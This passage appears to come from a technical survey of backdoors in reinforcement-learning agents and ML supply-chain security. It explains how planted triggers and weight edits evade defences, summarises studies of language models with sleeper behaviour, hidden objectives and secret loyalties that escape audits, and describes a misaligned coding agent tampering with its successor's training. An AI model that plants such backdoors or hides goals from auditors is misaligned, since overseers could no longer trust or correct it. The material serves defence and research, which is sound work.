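Projection and BIRD need a clean environment. In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue that users often can't build one. For a self-driving car, this would require a simulator of real roads and traffic, which an attacker might also be able to use. SHINE instead works with recordings from the environment where the agent operates, including runs in which the trigger appeared and the agent failed.

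SHINE first trains a statistical model to predict the total reward of each run from its steps. The weights the model gives to the steps indicate which ones contributed most to a failure. SHINE then reconstructs the trigger by finding the smallest part of the observation that still makes the agent choose the same action at those steps. For example, if a patch in the corner of the screen caused the action, the method can blank out the rest of the screen without changing the action. As in BIRD, the agent then learns to act properly when the trigger is present, while a penalty limits changes to its behaviour elsewhere.

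The reconstructed triggers matched the real ones with F1 scores of at least 0.93 in every setting. In Space Invaders, SHINE raised the agent's score in the poisoned environment from 108 to 833, while ordinary retraining in the same environment raised it to 639. Clean agents lost little or no performance when treated with SHINE, so a user could apply it without first determining whether an agent was backdoored.

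Identifying a trigger from failed runs is only possible after an attack has happened. Yuan and colleagues found that 20 failed runs were enough, but they accept that even one may be too many in a critical application. The attack also has to lower the reward. If an agent leaks a customer's data but still completes the order, like the one in *Malice in Agentland*, there is no failed run to analyse.

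SHINE assumes a trigger of fixed shape and position. When Yuan and colleagues tried to plant a moving trigger in Pong, the attack worked poorly, lowering the agent's score by at most 30.3%. SHINE might not work against a more effective attack of this kind.

### Raising an alarm while the agent runs

Other defences leave the agent unchanged and monitor for signs that a trigger is active. A user can then stop the agent or hand control to a person.

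After showing that projection can fail, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis looked at the activity of individual neurons. Their agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava, and the trigger was a cross made of lava squares. They recorded 64 neurons over 10,000 clean runs to find each one's normal range. Their detector flags a run when too many neurons leave their normal ranges. The best version flagged 92% of triggered runs and 3% of clean ones.

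That result is somewhat optimistic. They compared nine detectors at 80 cut-offs and chose the best by its performance on triggered runs that a real defender wouldn't have. False alarms would also outnumber real triggers if triggers were rare. With one triggered run in 10,000, a 3% error rate means about 300 false alarms for each triggered run.

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) requires only the agent's observations and actions. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each of its predictions, to 20,000 runs in a clean environment. The uncertainty rises when the agent departs from its normal behaviour. The detector evaluates each step as it happens, using earlier recordings to fill in the rest of the run.

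The detector ranked a triggered step above an ordinary one about 86% of the time on average, where chance is 50%, both for patches on the screen and for triggers made of an opponent's moves. Against Q-Incept in Pong, it caught 75% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary ones. At that rate, an agent that makes ten decisions a second would set off a false alarm about once a second, far too often to call a person each time.

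Guo and Huang also tested hard-coded backdoors, in which ordinary program code switches to a separate malicious policy when the trigger appears. *PolicyCleanse* and several detectors borrowed from image classification fell to about 0.5. SHINE scored 0.83 when the trigger was a patch and 0.81 when it was an opponent's moves, while PolicyGuard scored 0.87 and 0.88. Such a backdoor needs program code, so a user who accepts only a file of weights avoids it.

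Each of these defences relies on something that an attacker might also control.

| Defence | Clean environment | Access to the agent | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace projection | needed | actions only | the trigger lies outside the safe subspace |
| BIRD | needed | weights and value network | the value network reflects the poisoned rewards; the retraining code is clean |
| SHINE | not needed | weights and recorded failures | the reward reveals the failure; the retraining code is clean |
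| Activation analysis | needed | weights | the trigger causes unusual activity in many neurons |
| PolicyGuard | needed | observations and actions | triggered behaviour differs from normal behaviour |

The condition on retraining code matters because a compromised component, such as TrojanentRL's rollout buffer, would plant the backdoor again during the repair.

### A backdoor written into finished weights

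InfrectroRL, the weight-editing attack by Vyas and colleagues, needs no access to the training process or its data. It edits the weights of a trained network to create a path with one neuron in each layer. The first neuron responds only to the trigger, and the others amplify its signal until the network selects the target action. The edit takes minutes of computing time.

In six Atari games, the edited agents took the target action in more than 99% of triggered cases. Without the trigger, they earned 85% to 100% of a clean agent's return. Vyas and colleagues then applied SHINE and BIRD to agents with either a TrojDRL or an InfrectroRL backdoor. The table gives the agents' average scores afterwards. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.

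| Defence | Backdoor | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330 | 545 |
| SHINE | InfrectroRL | −20.4 | 5 | 190 |
| BIRD | TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275 | 548 |
| BIRD | InfrectroRL | −19.9 | 16.9 | 263.5 |

Both defences failed on the InfrectroRL agents, though less completely in Space Invaders. Scores there after BIRD ranged from 115 to 620, and a clean agent scores about 600, so at least one run recovered.

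BIRD probably fails because the value network never learned from false rewards, so nothing trained it to rate triggered states highly. Retraining with the wrong trigger wouldn't help much either. The networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input, and the weights into such a neuron don't change while its output is zero. The hidden path can therefore survive any amount of training that doesn't activate it.

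SHINE's failure is harder to explain, because SHINE works from the agent's failed runs rather than the value network. Vyas and colleagues report only the final scores, so it is unclear whether SHINE missed the trigger or found it but failed to make the agent unlearn it. In the PolicyGuard experiments, SHINE could still identify the steps at which a hard-coded backdoor was active, which weakly suggests the second explanation.

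Vyas and colleagues recommend activation analysis as a more promising approach, but they didn't try it on InfrectroRL. A detector that counts unusual neurons could miss a path with only one neuron per layer. One that checked each neuron separately might do better but raise more false alarms.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods assume that a backdoor leaves a trace. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a backdoor can leave no trace that a polynomial-time test would detect, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

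One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The attacker adds such a check to the classifier. If fine details of an input encode a valid signature for the rest of it, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it gives its normal answer. A tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, but one who can read the whole model might notice the check.

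The paper's stronger result holds even against a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but only for a narrow class of models. The main example uses random Fourier features, where the first layer is random and only the last layer is trained. The attacker draws the first layer's random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling this distribution apart from the honest one would mean solving continuous learning with errors, which researchers have linked to hard problems about lattices, the regular grids of points used in modern cryptography. A similar proof for shallow networks of random ReLU neurons assumes that it is hard to find a hidden sparse direction in noisy data.

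These theorems are about classifiers and apply only partly to reinforcement learning. A policy also turns an input into an output, so an attacker could add the same signature check to a game-playing agent, and no feasible amount of play by someone without the key would reveal it. The stronger proof doesn't cover a deep network in which PPO or GRPO changes every layer. It also applies only if the attacker controls the training or its random numbers, and a simulator's developer usually controls neither.

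The trigger also differs, because a signature depends on the rest of the input and has to arrive almost exactly as the attacker wrote it. A camera that sees a sticker from changing distances would probably garble the signature. Under its assumptions, the theorem rules out an efficient scanner that finds every backdoor in every kind of model. Given these differences, it gives no reason to think that TrojDRL, Daze or InfrectroRL is undetectable.

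### Removal without detection

A user doesn't have to detect a backdoor to disable it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) describes methods that calculate the answer for an input from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen inputs, so the user doesn't rely on the model's answer to the original input.

For example, suppose the correct answer for a number x is the remainder of 3x after division by 101. A model gives the correct answer for every x from 0 to 100 except 40, where an attacker has planted a false one. To find the answer for 40, the user picks a random number r, queries the model on r and 40 + r, and subtracts the first answer from the second. With r = 17, the model returns 51 for 17 and 70 for 57, and the difference, 19, is the correct answer for 40. Only two of the 101 possible choices of r, 0 and 40, would require querying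 the model on 40 itself. Repeating the calculation with several values of r and taking the most common result makes a mistake very unlikely.

This works because the user knows the form of the correct rule and the model is right about most inputs. The 2024 proofs cover tasks whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function described well by a few strong wave-like components. These conditions apply to the task, not the model, so an attacker can't evade them with a cleverer backdoor, and the user doesn't need the model's weights.

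Few reinforcement learning tasks seem to meet these conditions. Nobody knows a simple formula that relates a camera image to the best movement of a robot arm, and an engineer who had one would have little need to train an agent. Subspace projection is the closest practical equivalent. It also treats every policy the same way, without first identifying which ones are backdoored, but it depends on an assumption about the trigger, which the attacker chooses.

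### Auditing language models for planted goals

Planted behaviour is also hard to find and remove in language models. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. Further safety training, including reinforcement learning, did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely and behave well on all other prompts. Sanderson and colleagues had more success against their backdoor with clean preference training.

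A planted goal can be harder to look for than a backdoor, because it may influence many answers slightly and have no fixed trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal, using methods that included searching the data and breaking the model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. Four teams and one model are a small sample, and the training data contained documents describing the flaws, which an attacker would try to avoid leaving behind.

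Later evidence also suggests that conversation alone is a poor way to audit a model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to favour a particular person or organisation under narrow conditions. Auditors with a realistic amount of information but no access to the weights could not distinguish these models from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form.

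## Protecting training code before it runs

Tests on a finished model can miss a backdoor, so stopping altered code from running is safer. Simulators, rollout buffers and most graders are ordinary programs, so standard methods for protecting software also work on them.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

A hash is a short number that a fixed calculation derives from a file. The most common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one character, such as a minus sign in the code that computes the advantage, produces a completely different hash. Finding a second file with the same hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ (10⁷⁷) attempts. A developer who knows the correct hash can therefore detect any change to the file. But the hash doesn't identify who wrote the file, and it is useless if the attacker can replace the hash along with the file.

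A digital signature ties the file to a publisher, who uses a private key to calculate

σ = Sign(private key, H(file)),

where H is the hash. Anyone with the file, σ and the public key can check that they match. If they do, someone who had the private key signed exactly this file. That person may be the publisher or a thief.

A provenance record is a signed statement of how a file was produced. For a simulator, it might list the hash of the finished package, the source repository and exact version, the build instructions and the service that ran the build. The user has to compare these entries with the expected ones, because a record can accurately describe a build from the wrong repository.

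Hashes can also protect a history of events, such as who approved a change. In a tamper-evident log, the hash of each entry covers the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entry i).

Altering or removing an old entry in the log changes every later hash, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the tampering. The log helps investigators after an attack but does not prevent one.

### From source code to training run

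Training code starts in a repository that records every change. A project can require a second person to approve each change before it takes effect. A careful reviewer might spot a reversed sign in the advantage, which automated tests could easily miss. However, the repository can only check that the change and its approval come from different accounts, so one person who controls two accounts can get around the rule.

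Next, the program installs its dependencies, which are packages from other developers, and these install further packages. An installer normally takes the newest version it finds. Pinning gives it a fixed list of versions and hashes instead, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. Someone must then update the list to get security fixes, and each update means trusting the publisher again.

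A build turns the source and its dependencies into a finished package. In an isolated build, the build machine has no network connection and can use only the listed inputs. It should also have no access to the credentials for publishing the result. A reproducible build produces the same file, bit for bit, whenever anyone repeats it from the same source. Two organisations can then build the program separately and compare hashes, and an attacker would have to corrupt both build systems in the same way to escape notice.

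Finally, when someone launches the training run, the launching system can check the package's hash and signature and record who started the run. It should also check the settings, because changing the learning rate, random seed or environment affects what the agent learns even if the code stays the same. These checks cover what the developer meant to run, but proving that the approved code actually ran requires other methods.

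### What the standards guarantee

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a publisher protects its builds. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels.

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | none | none |
| L1 | a provenance record | against mistakes |
| L2 | a signed record from a hosted build service | against tampering after the build |
| L3 | a hardened build service | against tampering during the build |

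Even at L3, a build service given malicious source code will produce a malicious package with an accurate record. A package's level also doesn't extend to its dependencies. SLSA dropped its requirements for source code in version 1.0 and restored them in version 1.2 as a separate track. Level 2 of that track covers the history of changes, level 3 adds continuous enforcement of the project's own rules, and level 4 adds review by two people.

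in-toto covers the whole sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files pass from one to the next. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A user can then confirm that the authorised parties did every step and that nobody changed a file in between. in-toto does not check whether the authorised parties acted honestly. SLSA's provenance records use in-toto's format.

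Sigstore addresses the theft of signing keys. The signer logs in through an identity provider and receives a certificate valid for about ten minutes, so there is no permanent key to steal. A public tamper-evident log records the signature. The user learns which person or automated workflow signed the file, but an attacker who takes over that account or workflow can produce valid signatures.

Google (2023) proposed applying SLSA and Sigstore to machine learning models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, that signs models of any format and size. According to OpenSSF, the signature format is the same whether users sign through Sigstore, with certificates or with ordinary key pairs. Later that year, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) extended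 the goal to include tamper-proof records of how a model was developed.

Model signing would help against someone who uploads an altered copy of a finished policy, because it would no longer match the original signature. The attacker could sign the altered file under another identity, so the user has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a check in which the user names the signer and the identity provider.

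If a malicious rollout buffer plants a backdoor during training, the creators will sign a model they did not intend, and the signature will be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that a signature confirms the model is exactly what its creators intended.

### torchtriton: a package with the right name

In December 2022, the daily test version of PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own server. An attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and the standard installer gave PyPI's version priority. From 25 to 30 December, users who installed the test version on Linux received the attacker's package. It could copy login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory to an outside server.

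The malicious program ran only if other code loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. PyTorch's stable version was unaffected. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

Reviewing PyTorch's source would not have revealed the attack, because the attacker never changed it. Pinning torchtriton to a known hash would have stopped the attack, but people who install test versions want new files every day. A script that fetched each day's hash from PyPI would have pinned the malicious file. Requiring PyTorch's signature on the package would have worked better, since the attacker did not have PyTorch's key.

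### xz: a maintainer with a valid key

The xz backdoor (CVE-2024-3094) came from inside the project. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz, a compression library found on nearly every Linux machine, for about two years and gained the right to publish releases. Two versions released in early 2024 let whoever held a secret key run commands on a machine through its remote login service.

The harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as binary test data. The script that added it to the library during the build was only in the release archive that Linux distributions downloaded. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins had become about half a second slower. By then the affected versions had reached several test distributions but few stable ones.

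Jia Tan signed the releases, so the signatures were valid. A reproducible build from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Building from the repository would have left out the script and disabled the attack. Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown the extra script, but such archives normally contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone was not suspicious. An in-toto layout could have required a build service to generate those files from the repository, so that the maintainer could not add one by hand.

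A second reviewer might not have helped, because a reviewer can read almost nothing in binary test data. The project also had very few maintainers who could have done the review.

### LiteLLM, March 2026: a compromised security scanner

In 2026, attackers twice compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs send requests to many language models. A developer might install it so that a training environment can use a language model as its grader.

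The March attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. Its maker, Aqua, disclosed a breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days. Aqua later said the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). On 19 March, the criminal group TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy.

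LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically. The scanner ran in the same environment as the other build steps, so it could read the tokens for publishing to PyPI. On 24 March, the group used those tokens to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM lists the shared build environment among the causes. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock later examined 433,909 stolen files and linked many of them to 2,488 corporate domains. The company CloudSEK cautioned that such figures measure exposure rather than confirmed breaches.

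Pinning Trivy to a known hash, or running it on a machine that held no publishing tokens, would have prevented the LiteLLM compromise. Reviewing LiteLLM's source would not have stopped the attack, because the attackers added nothing to the main repository. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, users of its official container image, which pinned its dependencies, were not affected.

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package that users must be tricked into choosing, but in this attack the malicious code came in a package they already trusted (PyPI, 2026). PyPI recommended Trusted Publishing, which replaces stored tokens with temporary credentials for an approved workflow, and LiteLLM adopted it. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia also announced isolated test environments, a separate repository for releases and signed container images.

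### LiteLLM, October 2026: a signed malicious release

These changes did not prevent a second attack. On 21 October, LiteLLM's "own release pipeline built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's later analysis. In May, someone at LiteLLM had accidentally published the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. The team noticed the mistake but never revoked the key. To submit code changes, the platform held an access token belonging to the owner of all LiteLLM's repositories. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to take that token, then obtained the tokens of two engineers.

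Publishing a LiteLLM release had required approval from an account tied to one office laptop. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could trigger a release and any other engineer could approve it. This allowed a single attacker to trigger the release with one stolen token and approve it with another.

Early accounts add two details, although LiteLLM warns that some of its first updates contained mistakes. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the attacker switched off the repository's protections and changed the workflow to take its source from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the genuine BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. The official source for version 1.107.0 was clean, so a user who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker used a third account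 to delete the workflow records. A log stored elsewhere would have preserved that evidence but would not have stopped the release.

The container image's build records contained the misspelled repository name. Users' software could have rejected the image automatically by comparing that name with the expected one. Checking the signature would not have helped, because the genuine pipeline had made it. In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with Sigstore's temporary keys. This reduces the risk of key theft but would not have stopped the October attack.

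The package received about 49,000 downloads in under two hours. Its malicious code was in files that Python runs at startup, so it ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. A Python module can replace functions in other modules while a program is running, so a package that the training code never uses could, for example, replace the function that computes the loss. A list of pinned dependencies therefore has to cover everything installed alongside the training program.

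### Which safeguards would have worked

The table considers a user or a Linux distribution that applied one safeguard and nothing else.

| Safeguard | torchtriton, 2022 | xz, 2024 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the public source | no | unlikely | no | no |
| Pinning to an older version's hash | yes | until the next update | yes | yes |
| Requiring the publisher's signature | yes | no | only if the attackers could not reach the signing key | no |
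| Checking the recorded source repository | yes, if a missing record means rejection | yes, if a build service makes the archive | yes, if a missing record means rejection | yes |
| Rebuilding from the public repository | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Waiting a week before installing | yes | no | yes | yes |

Rebuilding does best because none of these attackers put a complete, working attack in the public source. The October attacker, who had the owner's token, could have done so. Every rebuild would then have contained the malware, though reviewers could have seen the change.

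Waiting to install new releases protects against attacks that others discover quickly. The malicious versions of xz were public for about five weeks, and the delay would have been useless if everyone had waited and nobody had examined them.

Developers can also install fewer packages. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including mistralai, a package for using Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of installing the package.

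The Python packages stole credentials and files, and the xz backdoor gave remote access. No public report suggests that any of these attackers altered a learning algorithm. But code that can read a machine's credentials during installation can usually also change the machine's other packages, so an attacker could use the same route to plant a malicious rollout buffer.

### Thompson's compiler and the independent check

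Rebuilding a program also requires trusting the compiler that translates its source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reading source code cannot establish whether a compiler is trustworthy.

Thompson first changed a compiler so that it recognised the source of the Unix login program and added a secret password to the compiled version. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this. He then made the compiler also recognise its own source and add both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. After compiling this version once, he could restore the original source, because the compiled compiler still contained both changes and passed them on to every later version. The compiled login program then had a backdoor, even though its source and the compiler's source were harmless.

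David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. Let S be the compiler's source and A the suspect compiled program, which its makers say they produced by compiling S with A itself. The checker needs a second, independent compiler, T, and makes two new programs:

X = S compiled by T,
Y = S compiled by X.

X will not match A bit for bit, because T produces different instructions. But if T has not been tampered with, X does what S specifies, as does an uncorrupted A. X and A should then produce the same output from the same source, so Y should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes, Y will lack them and will not match A.

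T can have flaws as long as it compiles S correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden changes as A, so an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in advance. The method also requires compilation to be reproducible. It proves only that A matches S, so someone still has to read S.

Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a machine learning compiler, to insert backdoors. Rebuilding such a compiler from reviewed source with independent tools is a more useful check than compiling a policy with two different compilers and comparing its actions, because the actions would match on every test that lacked the trigger. Rebuilding would not catch the attack in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, which exploits the rounding differences of an unmodified compiler.

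### Insiders

Jia Tan had every permission needed to publish xz. *AI Integrity*, by Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne, recommends that AI developers prepare for insiders like this. Changing a training dataset, updating the filters that remove poisoned data, and releasing a model should each require approval from several people. Tamper-proof logs should record who approved a release and what testing took place. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storing datasets where nobody can overwrite them, keeping copies in different places, and checking the hashes regularly.

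They would also divide knowledge by having separate teams build separate filters, so that no insider knows how to get past all of them. They admit that this slows work and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. They suggest occasionally feeding each filter samples it should reject, to detect tampering.

Hashes work well for a finished model, which should never change. During training, every update changes the weights, so there is no fixed hash to check them against. Banerjee and Aarne propose keeping a record of every update, which could include the weights before and after, the batch of data, the random seed and the optimiser's internal state. They expect storage to be a serious obstacle. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one copy takes 2 terabytes, so saving the weights alone for 100,000 updates would take 200 petabytes.

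Executives are harder to guard against than engineers because they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the review that follows. An approval rule offers little protection against a chief executive who can suspend it. Relaxing a rule can be dangerous even when the intentions are good, as the October attack on LiteLLM shows. The people who relaxed the rule in that case wanted two engineers to be able to send customers bug fixes every day.

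Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to publish voluntary standards with three levels of protection. The lowest would withstand disgruntled employees and criminal groups with about ten skilled people and up to $1 million. The middle level would withstand attackers with about 100 people and $10 million, which is typical of many foreign intelligence operations, and the highest would withstand attackers with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. They concede that many of the measures would slow developers down enough to discourage adoption, and that protection at the highest level needs further research.

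Laboratories' published commitments have concentrated on theft. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, activated in May 2025, is meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets its security levels by how well they prevent theft. Some of the same controls also protect against tampering, such as Anthropic's requirement that a second person authorise access to weights and its stricter management of changes to its systems. Others, such as a limit on how much data can leave a server, slow a thief but have no effect on someone who changes one line of training code. *AI Integrity* notes that RAND, a research organisation, has set out security levels for protecting weights from theft, but that no equivalent exists for tampering.

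### Whether to guard code or data first

Banerjee and Aarne give lower priority to attacks that don't use poisoned data, mostly because such attacks are easier to detect. Weights set to zero are easy to spot, and adding random noise makes the model suddenly worse than its last saved copy. They make an exception for an attacker who replaces the whole model with a poisoned one, and recommend signing each saved copy to prevent this. They don't examine bugs planted in training software to slow a developer's progress, but call such attacks "quite plausible".

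Their examples of tampering are crude. InfrectroRL's edits leave a policy's normal performance largely intact, so there would be no sudden drop to reveal them. Signed copies would expose these edits if they were made after signing, but would not expose a malicious rollout buffer, because the buffer corrupts the model before anyone signs it.

The argument for focusing on data is strongest for large language models, because an outsider can put text on a public website without breaking into anything. Filters also have to be extremely accurate. *AI Integrity* gives the example of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens with a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. If the attack needs 250 poisoned documents to survive filtering, as in an earlier experiment, the attacker has to plant about 287 million tokens, or 0.0003% of the training data. Hashes and signatures don't help, because they only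 confirm that the developer has the same poisoned text that the attacker published.

It makes sense to secure training code first, even for a developer who will eventually put far more effort into checking data, because the data checks depend on the code. A data filter is itself a program, and Banerjee and Aarne list replacing it with a weaker one among the attacks to prevent. Altered training code can also change the data after every filter has finished. Pinning dependencies and separating build steps take little effort compared with searching trillions of tokens, and they would have stopped real attacks.

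In reinforcement learning, protecting code and protecting data overlap, because a simulator is a program that produces the training data. Pinning the simulator to a fixed version and checking its signature stops outsiders from tampering with it. Neither measure stops an attack like Daze, in which the simulator's author is the attacker and the signature is genuine.

### When AI writes the code

Banerjee and Aarne cite a report by Boris Cherny, the creator of the coding agent Claude Code, that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025. An agent that submits code needs credentials, and LiteLLM's agent platform held a token with far more permissions than its task required. A token limited to proposing changes in one repository would have given the attacker much less access.

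Banerjee and Aarne warn that a misaligned coding agent could tamper with the training of its successor, much as Thompson's compiler corrupted later versions of itself. The agent's changes to code would remain in the source, where a reviewer could find them. But if the reviewer is a copy of the same model, it may share the agent's flaw or deliberately ignore the change.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government agencies buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check one another's work. Training code could be checked the same way, with one company's model reviewing code written by another's. This resembles Wheeler's use of an independent compiler, but it is a weaker check. Wheeler's method leads to identical files if neither compiler has been tampered with, but even uncompromised models can disagree about whether a line of code is safe. Both models may also have been trained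 on the same poisoned public repositories.

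## Proving that the declared training run took place

Signed packages and build records show which training program a developer meant to run, but a customer or regulator may also want evidence that the developer ran it. The trainer claims that particular code, data and random seeds produced particular weights, and a verifier tests that claim without trusting the trainer's machines. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of an education company that pays a service to train a large language model on the company's own material. The service could add other data, plant a backdoor, or stop training early to save money.

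The obvious check is to repeat the run and compare the weights. This takes as much computation as the original run, and the weights often differ even when the trainer is honest. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of an addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Different types of graphics processor (GPU), the chips that do most of the computation in training, add numbers in different orders, and thousands of updates magnify the differences. The two sets of weights then have different hashes even without tampering.

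### Recomputing a sample of the steps

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a cheaper check. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records the batches and settings for the steps in between. The verifier loads a saved checkpoint θₜ, repeats the next k steps to get θ′ₜ₊ₖ, and accepts the segment if

‖θ′ₜ₊ₖ − θₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ must be larger than ordinary rounding differences but much smaller than the distance between two honest runs. Jia and colleagues designed the method to settle disputes over who trained a model and to check work from untrusted machines. They argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as training.

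Suppose a run has 1,000 steps with a checkpoint after each, and the trainer altered 10 of them. The verifier recomputes 50 steps at random. The chance that all 10 altered steps are among the 950 unchecked ones is

(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (941/991) ≈ 0.60,

so the chance of catching at least one is about 40%. Raising it to 95% would mean recomputing about 260 steps. If the trainer altered only one step, 50 checks would catch it 5% of the time.

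A dishonest trainer may need to alter very few steps, because one step can replace all the weights. Jia and colleagues therefore recompute the steps with the largest weight changes first. If the 10 altered steps were among the 50 largest, the verifier would catch all of them with the same amount of computation. However, a trainer who knows this rule can keep the altered steps small, so it makes sense to recompute some random steps as well.

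### Forged training records

Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged valid records using significantly fewer resources than honest training. The forger starts with a finished model, invents the earlier checkpoints, and adjusts the training examples until an update from each checkpoint leads to the next. The verifier's recomputation succeeds, although the run never happened. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes forgeries that need even fewer resources, and concludes that a provably secure version would require a better theory of how training behaves.

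The tolerance δ is another weakness. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints can lie within the allowed distance. A forger could also draw a path between two unrelated models, divide it into steps shorter than δ and declare a tiny learning rate. Recomputing a step would then hardly move the weights, so the result would stay within δ of the next forged checkpoint. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) blocks this attack by dividing the error by the distance the weights moved.

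Choi and colleagues want the trainer to prove which data produced a model. They prevent made-to-order examples by calculating the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r),

where H is a hash, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a number the trainer chooses. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example reshuffles the whole order, so a forger can't design an example for a particular checkpoint. The rule also blocks the batch-order attack of Shumailov and colleagues, and gives the trainer much less freedom to tamper with random numbers.

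They also test what the model remembers. For a training example d and weights θ, they calculate

M(d, θ) = average loss on examples kept out of training − loss on d.

This number tends to jump just after the model trains on d and then decline slowly. If it doesn't jump at the right checkpoint, the trainer probably invented that checkpoint or skipped the data. The verifier only has to run the model, which takes little enough compute to do for every segment.

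The main tests used GPT-2, with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Testing 1% of the data took 1.3% of the computation of the original training, not counting any segments the verifier chose to retrain. The tests detected a record made by joining two runs, checkpoints made by averaging others, and segments in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

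Undeclared data is harder to find, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and retraining that segment confirmed the tampering. A verifier who retrained one of the 18 segments at random would have found it only 6% of the time. A trainer might hide the unusual movement by temporarily lowering the learning rate. Choi and colleagues concede that their method misses modest additions to a few segments and small edits to the weights, either of which could plant a backdoor.

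### Repeating the whole run

An auditor who repeats every step doesn't depend on sampling, but has to prevent rounding differences from building up. Srivastava and colleagues do this by calculating with 64-bit numbers and rounding each layer's output to 32 bits. The trainer's and auditor's machines then usually agree, but they can differ when a value is very close to a rounding boundary. For example, if both were rounding to whole numbers, the trainer's machine might compute a value as 2.4999 and round it to 2, while the auditor's computes it as 2.5001 and rounds it to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

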